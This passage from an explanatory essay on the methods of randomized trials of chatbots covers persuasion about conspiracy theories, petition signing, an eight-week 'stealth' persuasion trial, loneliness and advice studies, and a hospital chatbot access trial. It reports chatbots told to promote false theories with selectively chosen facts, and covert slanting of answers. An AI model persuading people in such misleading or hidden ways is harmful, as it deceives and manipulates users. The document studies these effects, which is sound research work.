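| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These figures are changes from before to after the chat, because there was no group without a persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues left out such a group because earlier control participants, who chatted about something unrelated, hardly changed their beliefs. Let d be the average change that would have happened anyway. For the first row of the table, the effect of arguing for the theory is then a rise of 13.6 − d points, and the effect of arguing against it is a fall of 12.1 + d. If d were 3 points, the two effects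 would be 10.6 and 15.1, and debunking would look clearly stronger. The total distance between the groups, 25.7 points, does not depend on d. Random assignment therefore firmly supports the finding that the chatbot's side matters a great deal. The finding that both sides are about equally persuasive also requires d to be close to zero, which is plausible over a few minutes.

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually argued against the theories it was told to promote. It promoted them in only 21% of those conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. That figure is an intent-to-treat effect, which averages over all the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, so it doesn't show what happens when GPT-5.2 does promote one. Excluding the conversations where it didn't comply wouldn't solve this, because a model may refuse more often when a theory is absurd, and the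 remaining participants would then no longer match those whose model got the opposite instruction.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate had a similar but weaker effect. It refused or failed to argue for the theory about 15% of the time, and was less persuasive when it did argue for it. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, presumably because the chatbot chose suggestive facts and left out the context.

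Participants who had heard a case for a theory then had a second chat, in which the chatbot told them the first chat had misled them and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief ended up 5.8 points lower than it had started. This shows that people can be talked out of a new false belief, though outside an experiment, probably no one would correct them so promptly.

### Does changing an opinion change what people do?

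In the last of these experiments, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting it raised that share by less than 9 points with any of the four models, even though Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief at least as much as they lowered it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, though nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

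Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to an AI. Participants either discussed one of eight petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or had a neutral chat. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails. The persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment. In the second, it raised signing by 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations.

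The team then asked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also got the most signatures. For each version, they calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the 8 in the second. Because these correlations compare versions of the chatbot, they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

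The correlation estimates are also very imprecise. With 15 versions, an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with 8 versions, an estimate of 0.18 is compatible with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. In the second experiment, the versions also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

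In a more convincing direct comparison, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue was the best or nearly the best way to change opinions, but the worst way to get signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. This makes sense because supporters have little room to become more supportive but may never have gotten around to signing. A researcher who measured only opinions would miss the chatbots' effect on these supporters.

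In the study with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with AI, with a professional canvasser, or about something unrelated. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for the same charity, but they had to type their appeals, which may not be what they do best. Participants were also giving away part of a bonus they had just received, which is a much easier test of persuasion than asking them for £20 from their own bank accounts.

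### How much of the effect remains?

In the levers study, 36% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month in one set of chats and 42% in another. In the study with debaters and canvassers, the team contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The interval for the later effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

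These results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of it disappeared every month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. But the two studies used different models and issues, so they don't track the same effect over time.

Corrections of false captions faded faster. A week later, the chatbot group in Jaidka and colleagues' experiment had lost its advantage. Its score fell by 0.100 points relative to the control group's, about as much as it had gained (0.073 points in the comparable analysis). The team suspects that the chatbot left people worse at judging new claims, especially in India. But the overall decline is only borderline significant and mostly cancels the earlier gain, so it is better evidence that the benefit disappeared than that the chatbot did harm.

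An effect can also seem to grow after the conversation ends. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For other acts, the same people had a neutral chat. Among the 47 who answered again two weeks later, high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The researchers conclude that the effect lasted and strengthened.

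Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle even without persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives an act an 8 may have been in a harsh mood, and will probably give it a lower rating next time. In this study, the direction in which the chatbot pushed people depended on their first rating, so regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction. The control average stayed flat, but only because it combined high ratings that fell with low ones that may have risen.

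Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into high and low. Right after the chat, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly while the targeted ones stayed about the same. The effect is the gap between the two, which shrank, so for high ratings the effect seems to have partly faded.

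### When people quit

Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. In the experiment after the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people in the debunking group (roughly 8%) quit during or after the chat, compared with 3 in the pet chat group (under 2%) and none in the group that got a list of facts. If the chatbot annoyed people it couldn't convince and they left, the results from those who stayed would overstate how persuasive it was.

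In their main analysis, Costello and colleagues included the people who quit and set their final belief equal to their first one, as if the chatbot had no effect on them. With 8% of the group set to zero change, an effect of 7.5 points among those who finished would shrink to 6.9. This assumption is sensible but may overstate the chatbot's effect, because someone who quit out of irritation could end up believing the conspiracy theory more strongly.

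Lee bounds show how far selective dropout could move the estimate. The method assumes that anyone who would finish the debunking chat would also finish the pet chat. The pet group then includes some people who would have quit the debunking chat. Nobody knows which ones they are, so the researcher estimates the effect without them twice, assuming first that they had the highest belief scores in the pet group and then that they had the lowest.

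Suppose each group starts with 100 people, and 92 finish the debunking chat while 98 finish the pet chat. Among those who finish, average belief is 53 in the debunking group and 60 in the pet group, so debunking appears to lower belief by 7 points.

- If the extra people are the 6 strongest believers, with an average of 95, removing them lowers the pet group's average to 57.7. The effect is then −4.7 points.
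- If they are the 6 weakest believers, with an average of 10, removing them raises the average to 63.3, and the effect is −10.3 points.

Ignoring sampling error, the true effect lies between −10.3 and −4.7 for people who would have finished whichever chat they were assigned. The bounds don't cover people who dropped out because of the chatbot. They are narrower when few people drop out or when dropout rates are similar in both groups.

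In the Trump experiment, every effect that was significant in the main analysis kept the same sign at both extremes. After also allowing for sampling error, the effects on belief in people's own theory and in a cover-up remained distinguishable from zero in the comparison with the pet chat, but no effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in the comparison with the list of facts. Selective dropout might therefore explain the chatbot's advantage over the list in that experiment. It is a less likely explanation in the larger Kirk experiment, where all the significant effects passed the same test.

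People can also fail to return for a follow-up. A month after the Kirk experiment, returning participants from the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other well-known conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who hadn't come back. For example, if people who gave certain answers had a 50% chance of returning, each one who did return would count twice. The difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant. This weighting corrects only for traits the researchers have measured, whereas Lee bounds make no assumption about which traits matter.

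### Who is answering?

Nearly all these experiments rely on people who take online surveys for money, and some respondents may be software. Costello and colleagues hid an instruction in their survey that an AI system would probably follow but a person would not. They detected 3 automated respondents out of 976 survey starts in 2024, and 10 out of 2,249 in 2025. Both rates are below 0.5%, but the true rates could be higher, because a more capable AI agent might notice the instruction and ignore it. The check may also miss people who paste in a chatbot's answers to only some of the questions.

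If a share p of respondents is automated, the experiment estimates

(1 − p) × (effect on people) + p × (effect on bots)

Bots among the respondents would make the effect look smaller if they never changed their answers and larger if they readily changed them. For example, if 5% of respondents were bots that moved 40 points and the human respondents moved 7, the estimate would be 8.7 points. At the rates Costello and colleagues detected, even bots that moved the full 100 points would add less than half a point. Undetected bots would have to be much more common than detected ones to account for effects of 7 points or more.

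A panel of real people can also be unrepresentative. In the experiments on arguing for and against conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. A panel with a different mix of these people would show a different average change in belief, even with the same chatbot and instructions.

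Participants also agree in advance to spend time on whatever the survey contains. In the levers study, they could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they typically took seven, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would have such demanding political discussions outside a paid survey, and without those discussions, chatbots are unlikely to affect many voters this much.

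## Trials that follow people for weeks

To get closer to ordinary use, some researchers give participants a chatbot for days or weeks and randomly vary how it behaves or what participants talk to it about. These trials can also show whether many small effects add up or fade.

### A chatbot that waits for the topic

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. It argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

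Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-answer question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The percentage-point figures seem to be estimated separately from the standard-deviation figures. A two-answer question has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so a shift of 0.36 SD could be at most 18 points. The overt conversation had about 11 times the effect of stealth persuasion in standard deviations and about 21 times in percentage points, though the second ratio is rough because the 1-point effect of stealth persuasion is rounded.

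The unmodified chatbot is the natural control for both effects. If ordinary chatbots push people towards some view of the policy, they do so in all three groups, and the effect cancels out in the comparison. The trial therefore estimates the effect of slanting a chatbot, but it can't show how eight weeks with a chatbot compares with eight weeks without one.

The control group also lets researchers correct for regression to the mean, which could otherwise distort the results, as in Teng and colleagues' study of moral values. Regression to the mean affects every group equally, so researchers can measure how far everyone moved from their original view and subtract the movement in the control group.

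The stealth arguments could come at any point in the eight weeks, while the overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. In the levers study, around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the overt effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD in a month, still four times the stealth estimate.

### What a near-zero estimate rules out

An estimate of 0.034 SD could mean that stealth persuasion does almost nothing, or that the trial was too small to measure its effect well. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers calculate statistical power, the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if the true effect has a given size. By convention, they aim for at least 80%.

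The calculation starts with the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. With n people in each of two groups, and effects measured in standard deviations, it is

standard error = √(2(1 − R²) / n)

R² is the share of the variation in final answers that people's initial answers explain. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to be significant 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

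The table illustrates this for a trial the size of Velez and colleagues', assuming three equal groups of about 1,053 people and no dropouts.

| Variation explained by first answers | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 95% interval around an estimate of 0.034 | People per group needed to detect 0.034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 SD | −0.05 to 0.12 | 13,600 |
| 50% | 0.09 SD | −0.03 to 0.09 | 6,800 |
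| 75% | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.08 | 3,400 |

Political opinions are fairly stable, so the bottom row may be the most realistic. Even in that row, the interval includes zero, and a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether stealth persuasion has an effect.

It could still rule out large effects. The interval ends at 0.12 SD in the top row, a third of the effect of the overt conversation, and at 0.08 SD in the bottom row, about a fifth. Under any of these assumptions, eight weeks of hidden arguments were less persuasive than the one overt conversation, though they could well have been a tenth as persuasive.

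The difference between stealth and overt persuasion is also much too large to be due to chance. It is 0.33 SD, more than seven standard errors even in the top row.

### Rare conversations or weak arguments?

The stealth chatbot's average effect depends on how often people raised the policy and how much each conversation changed their views. Very different combinations of the two can produce an average effect of 0.034 SD. If 80% of any effect persists from one week to the next, about 40% remains after four weeks, as in the levers study.

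- If everyone raised the policy once a week, each conversation would have to move them by only 0.008 SD, about 2% of the effect of the overt conversation.
- If 18% of people raised it once, in a random week, and nobody else ever did, each of those conversations could be just as persuasive as the overt one. About half of the effect would remain at the end on average, and 18% of half of 0.36 SD is roughly 0.03 SD.

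In the first case, a chatbot's hidden arguments have little effect even when people ask about the policy. In the second, the arguments are persuasive but seldom come up, and a company could increase their influence by having its chatbot steer people towards the topic. Velez and colleagues emphasize how seldom chatbots have the opportunity to persuade. They argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Other researchers dispute this conclusion.

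Researchers can separate the two cases by comparing the people in each group who raised the policy at least once. If the stealth chatbot behaves exactly like the unmodified one until the policy first comes up, it can't affect who raises it. The people who do should then be similar in both groups, and any later difference between them is the effect of slanted answers on people who ask about the policy. Comparing participants who raised the policy with those who didn't would reintroduce selection bias, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy differ from people who ask only about recipes. Comparing only people who raised it five times would also be a mistake, since an argumentative first answer may put some people off asking again.

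### How much people use a chatbot is their own choice

The same problem affects one of the best-known findings about chatbots and loneliness. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang of MIT and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, they compared the groups' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the user).

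People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. The researchers detected no significant effects of the voice or the type of conversation they assigned.

Only the second of these results comes from random assignment. Participants were randomly assigned to the engaging voice, but how long they used ChatGPT was partly their choice. Everyone was asked to use it for about five minutes a day, and those who spent half an hour chose to do so.

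The trial measured people's loneliness at the start, so researchers can compare heavy and light users who began equally lonely. This helps, but it can't account for what happens later. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week. She talks to the chatbot every night and reports more loneliness in the fourth week. The breakup happened after the first measurement, so in the data she looks like someone whom heavy use made lonelier. The chatbot may have made her loneliness worse, had no effect, or kept it from getting even worse.

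In the MIT Media Lab article, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily do harm. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to randomize the amount of use, for example by asking half of the participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the other half for 30. Some people would ignore the request, but the two groups would still be comparable if everyone were counted in the group they were assigned to.

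Everyone in the randomized trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT makes people lonelier than four weeks without it. Each voice and each type of conversation had about 327 people. Without adjustment for people's first answers, a comparison of two groups that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 0.22 SD or larger. If an engaging voice changed loneliness by 0.1 SD, a trial of this size would usually miss it.

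### Change over time is not a treatment effect

When a trial measures people several times, people in every group often change. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The study was shorter than the others, but it measured people after every session. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. The first remembered nothing from day to day, the second received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

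Participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session over the week. They also came to find it more competent and more useful. None of these trends differed detectably between the three groups, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalization.

Random assignment supports only part of that conclusion, namely that the two kinds of personalization had no detectable effect on closeness. But every participant had five sessions, so there is no control group for repeated exposure. Ratings might have risen because people got to know the chatbot, because the later topics suited it better, or because people's answers drifted upwards as they answered the same questions every day. Randomly assigning some participants to one session and others to five, with everyone surveyed on the last day, would separate these explanations.

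After five days, both the people whose chatbot had no memory and those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations said they were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether the chatbots caused this decline. It did randomly assign people to different chatbots, and those whose chatbot had a survey profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than those with the memoryless one. They were also 0.25 points more comfortable asking friends, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

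Another finding shows why it is hard to attribute an effect to one feature of a chatbot. After the first session, people whose chatbot was designed to remember conversations were less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot had no memory, by 0.34 points. There were no earlier conversations to remember that day, so the two chatbots differed only in their instructions, which gave the first one guidance on how to personalize its replies. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance may explain the gap. Without the day-one measurement, readers could easily have attributed the gap to memory.

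Effect sizes from this trial are also not directly comparable with those from most other studies. Akbulut and colleagues report that closeness rose by 0.19 SD per day, where the SD is the variation left after their statistical model accounts for stable differences between people. For closeness, that SD is about 0.8 points. Researchers usually divide by the variation between people, which is about twice as large here, judging by the published standard errors. That would put the rise closer to 0.09 SD per day. The change in people's answers is the same either way, but the 0.19 is in different units from Velez and colleagues' 0.034.

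### The chatbots that researchers don't control

Participants in a long trial can use other chatbots whenever they like. Someone in the stealth group might ask about the economic policy six times in eight weeks, four times on her own ChatGPT account and twice on the study's slanted chatbot. If the effects of separate conversations add up, the trial would find a third of the effect that six slanted conversations would have had on her. ChatGPT might also give her the opposing arguments, which would reduce the effect further.

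Whether participants' use of other chatbots outside the study is a flaw depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. If the concern is that one company might slant its product while its competitors don't, outside use is part of the situation and belongs in the estimate. But it makes the estimate too small if the concern is a slant shared by every major chatbot. A custom-built chatbot that someone opens mainly for a study may also be a poor stand-in for measuring the effect of a slant in the chatbot they rely on for nearly everything.

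Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their use of other AI systems and found that their results held when they controlled for it. This makes it less likely that a chance difference in outside use between the groups explains the results. It doesn't show what the effects would have been without any outside use, because controlling for outside use only compares people whose use was similar.

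Controlling for outside chatbot use can even introduce bias if the assigned chatbot affects that use. Suppose some people find a chatbot with no memory annoying and turn to ChatGPT for advice instead. The heavy ChatGPT users in that group would then include these annoyed participants, making them a different mix of people from the heavy users in other groups. Researchers can avoid this by controlling only for use reported before the trial, or by testing whether the effect is smaller among people who already used other chatbots a lot.

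### People who choose AI and people who don't

In most trials, participants use whatever chatbot the researchers give them, even if they would never have opened one for that purpose. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied people who would choose an AI separately from those who would not. In two of their experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text chat. Participants knew whether they were talking to an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) or to another participant.

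Among people who had chosen AI, those assigned to AI rated the support more highly than those assigned to a person, but AI had no such advantage among people who had chosen a person. Both comparisons are randomized, because people within each group were randomly assigned to AI or a person.

A trial that never asked for people's preferences would have estimated a mixture of the two effects:

average effect = p × (effect on people who choose AI) + (1 − p) × (effect on people who choose a person)

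Here p is the share who choose AI. If AI support improves ratings by 1 point among those who choose it and 0 among the rest, and 30% choose it, the average effect is 0.3 points. That average is useful to an employer who plans to replace a staffed helpline with a chatbot, but misleading for an app that people seek out, where the effect on users is closer to 1 point. Giving everyone the option they chose wouldn't measure either effect, because the people talking to AI would be a different kind of person from those talking to a human.

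The paper's title suggests that choosing AI makes its support better, but the design can't show this because Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants' partners, not their preferences. The people who chose AI already believed that it was less judgmental than a person and gave better advice, so they might have liked it more even if nobody had asked them to choose. To find out whether having a choice matters, researchers would have to ask only a random half of participants which partner they wanted.

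Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. Shi and colleagues left out conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages. Of the 596 people assigned to AI, 529 remained in the analysis, a loss of 11%. About half of the 1,069 people in the human condition were listeners, and of the roughly 535 who were there to share an experience, 415 remained, a loss of about 22%. If human listeners barely replied in many of the missing conversations, leaving out those conversations made human support look better than it was, and AI's true advantage may be larger than the estimate.

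Talking to AI also made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it the first time. To see whether this happens over a longer period, Shi and colleagues analyzed a 28-day study with OpenAI, which appears to be the same trial of 981 people that produced the loneliness findings. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they turned personal. Random assignment supports this finding to the extent that the comparison is between people told to discuss personal topics and people told to discuss something else. Comparing conversations that happened to become personal with ones that didn't would provide much weaker evidence, because people who open up to a chatbot may already be losing interest in talking to anyone else.

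### Do people act on the advice?

A long follow-up also lets researchers ask what people did after talking to a chatbot. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes, then surveyed them again two to three weeks later. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% came back for the second survey, with no sign that the rate differed between groups.

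Of the participants who had discussed a problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. There is no estimate of what they would have done without it, so this figure doesn't measure how many people changed their behavior because of the chatbot. For example, someone with back pain who went for more walks after the chatbot suggested it may have already been planning to.

The control group doesn't provide the missing number, because the two groups were reporting on different actions. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the advice they got, a difference of 16 percentage points. But trying watercolors is not the same as talking to your manager about your workload, so the difference mixes people's willingness to listen to a chatbot with how easy, useful or obvious each suggestion was. To measure the effect of advice on behavior, researchers would need to ask both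 groups about the same action, such as whether they had seen a doctor in the past two weeks.

The comparison between versions of the advice chatbot is cleaner, because everyone in it had brought up the same kinds of problem. Luettgau and colleagues randomly gave some of the chatbots access to personal details that participants had entered earlier. With these details, 77.7% of people reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% without them. The interval for the 4-point difference runs from about 0.2 to 8 points, so personalization probably made people more likely to follow the advice, though perhaps only a little. People were also more likely to follow advice from conversations that contained a lot of it, but the researchers didn't randomize the amount, and a person who is eager to act may ask for more suggestions.

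Following the advice did not leave people noticeably better off than the control group, who talked to a chatbot about hobbies. Right after the conversation, the advice group's well-being was lower, which isn't surprising after 20 minutes discussing a personal problem. Two to three weeks later, there was no difference. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the comparison measures only the effect of the topic and the advice. Both conversations may have helped, or neither may have.

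*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups in July 2026. One group learned the recent inflation rate, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending and saving, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Varying the information and the conversation separately let the researchers measure how much a change in expected inflation altered people's spending, with and without advice.

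Most people asked about their household budget, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation did little to change their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it or their understanding of economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that many households know roughly what to expect but not how to respond. A study that tested only what people had learned about inflation would have found that the chatbot had very little effect.

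## Trials that randomize who gets access

In most of the trials described so far, researchers told people to talk to a chatbot. A hospital or an election office can usually offer a chatbot but not make people use it, and many will ignore the offer. In access trials, researchers reproduce this situation by offering a chatbot to people chosen at random. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the chatbot.

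### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long access trial at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in the summer of 2025. Patients booked appointments online, on average about a day ahead. A random half of those seeing participating doctors then received a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before the visit. The researchers used hospital records to see what the doctors prescribed and which tests they ordered. The main comparison is between 5,828 visits with the link and 5,838 without it, all to the same 117 doctors.

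Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%). Patients who were younger, male, employed or visiting for the first time were more likely to use it. About four in five conversations consisted of a single question and answer.

The chatbot's advice favored tests over medicines. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. It added a caution, for example about side effects, to 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 69.7% of its mentions of other medicines. Patients seldom raised these subjects. They mentioned other medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9% of its replies.

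Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Sending the link lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending didn't change detectably. These figures don't show whether patients were better off, since some of the prescriptions that weren't written may have been useful and some of the extra tests unnecessary.

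The advice had to reach the doctors through their patients. In a survey after the visit, 80.6% of chatbot users said they had told the doctor about it. The effects were larger among doctors who called patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful". Among these doctors, the link cut prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9, compared with 3.5 points and less than 1 point among other doctors. This is consistent with patients repeating the chatbot's advice to doctors who were willing to listen. But the doctors gave that rating after the trial, so their experience with chatbot users may have influenced some of the answers.

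Chen and colleagues attribute the cautious advice to developers' fear of legal liability. They sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, and all six recommended tests without reservation far more often than medicines. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%, so a hospital that chose another model might see a different effect. The range suggests that developers' choices matter, but it doesn't establish that fear of liability drives them. There are also good medical reasons to suggest a test before a drug when a program can't examine the patient.

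### From being offered a chatbot to using one

The 4.6-point drop is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the 83% of visits where the patient got the link but didn't use the chatbot. Comparing the 998 users with everyone else wouldn't isolate the effect of using it, because young, employed patients may need fewer prescriptions anyway.

Researchers can estimate the effect of use without making that comparison. Let p be the share of patients who would use the chatbot if they got the link. Because the link is random, the control group contains about the same share of such patients, although nobody knows which ones they are. If the link has no effect on people who ignore it, then

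intent-to-treat effect = p × (effect on people who would use it) + (1 − p) × 0

The complier effect, which is the effect on people who use the chatbot because they were offered it, is therefore the intent-to-treat effect divided by p:

prescriptions: −4.6 / 0.171 ≈ −27 percentage points

tests: 2.7 / 0.171 ≈ 16 percentage points

If some people in the control group use the chatbot too, p is the difference in take-up between the groups. Economists call this method instrumental variables, and the random offer is the instrument. The table gives the trial's own estimates, which also adjust for patients' characteristics and for which doctor they saw. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

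| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of the link | Effect of use on compliers | 95% interval for the effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −26.7 points | −34 to −19 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 | −21 to −5 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 | −16 to −2 |
| A diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 | 7 to 25 |
| A return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7.0 | −15 to 1 |

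Dividing by 0.171 makes both the effect and its margin of error almost six times as large, so the complier effects are no more certain than the smaller effects they are calculated from.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba in which a random group of customer service agents got access to an AI assistant. Agents with higher customer ratings may have been less likely to use it, so a simple comparison between users and non-users could have made the assistant look worse than it was.

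### What the division assumes

The division works only if the offer is random, affects the outcome solely through use of the chatbot, and doesn't put anyone off using it. The hospital trial meets the first condition. A computer assigned the links, and patients in the two groups were very similar in age, sex and occupation and missed about the same share of appointments.

The link also could not have discouraged anyone from using the chatbot, because patients without the link had no way to use it. But the assumption could fail in an experiment on incivility like the one Fresh and Shin imagine, if a researcher used an uncivil opening message as an instrument for how heated the conversation becomes. The message would lead some people to respond in kind and others to back off.

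Suppose 40% of people respond to the message in kind and have a heated conversation instead of a calm one, while 20% back off and have a calm conversation instead of a heated one. A heated conversation raises distrust by 10 points in the first group and by 30 points in the second. The message then changes average distrust by 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 points and raises the share of heated conversations by 20 points. The researcher would divide −2 by 0.2 and conclude that heated conversations lower distrust by 10 points, even though they raise it in both groups.

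The weakest assumption in the hospital trial is that the link affected patients only through their use of the chatbot. Chen (2025) wrote in the trial's preregistration (the plan researchers file before they start), *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, that treated patients would also be "prompted to learn about their health conditions and prepare in advance". Control patients got only the usual confirmation. A treated patient might have ignored the link but still followed the prompt by looking up her symptoms or calling a cousin who is a nurse.

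If the message by itself lowered prescribing by g points for everyone, the complier effect on prescriptions would be a drop of (4.6 − g) / 0.171 points. That is 27 points if g = 0, 21 if g = 1, and 15 if g = 2. Because take-up is low, small violations of the assumption change the estimate a lot.

The results for traditional Chinese medicine give some reason for caution. The chatbot mentioned it in 11% of replies, which means at most about 14% of conversations, but the estimated drop in these prescriptions among users is 13 points. If specific warnings caused the drop, nearly every conversation that mentioned it must have prevented a prescription. Warnings about other drugs may instead have made patients wary of all medicines, or the message may have had its own effect. The estimate could also be too large by chance, since its interval includes drops as small as 5 points.

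Researchers could test the assumption by sending control patients the same advice to prepare, but without a link. They could also look at patients who almost never use the chatbot, such as the very old. If being sent the link changed those patients' prescriptions too, something other than the chatbot would have to be causing the change.

### Whom the complier effect covers

The 27-point drop applies to patients who use this chatbot when this hospital sends them a link. The trial doesn't estimate the effect on patients who ignored the link, who were older on average and might be less inclined to question a doctor whatever a chatbot told them. If a nurse sat down with patients and helped them use the chatbot, different people would use it, and the average effect on them could be larger or smaller.

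So the result doesn't show that prescribing would fall by 27 points if everyone used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues suggest that broad adoption could substantially change how much care people use. That may be true, but it requires later users to respond like the first 17%, and doctors to keep reacting the same way as they see more patients who have used the chatbot.

A hospital deciding whether to send the link to everyone who books online needs the intent-to-treat effect, because it accounts for people who will ignore the link. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template for stating such results that includes the population, the comparison and the period. Using that template, the result here would be roughly that, among people who booked online at one Sichuan hospital in June 2025, sending a link to this chatbot lowered the chance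 of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points compared with sending the usual confirmation.

### Did doctors treat their other patients differently?

A doctor who keeps seeing patients with doubts about antibiotics might start prescribing fewer antibiotics to everyone, including patients in the control group. This spillover would make the chatbot's effect look smaller than it is.

To test for this, Chen and colleagues randomized doctors as well as patients. They assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. Half of the exposed doctors' online patients got the link, and none of the unexposed doctors' patients did. The researchers could then compare the patients without the link in the two groups, who differed systematically only in whether their doctors also saw patients who had it.

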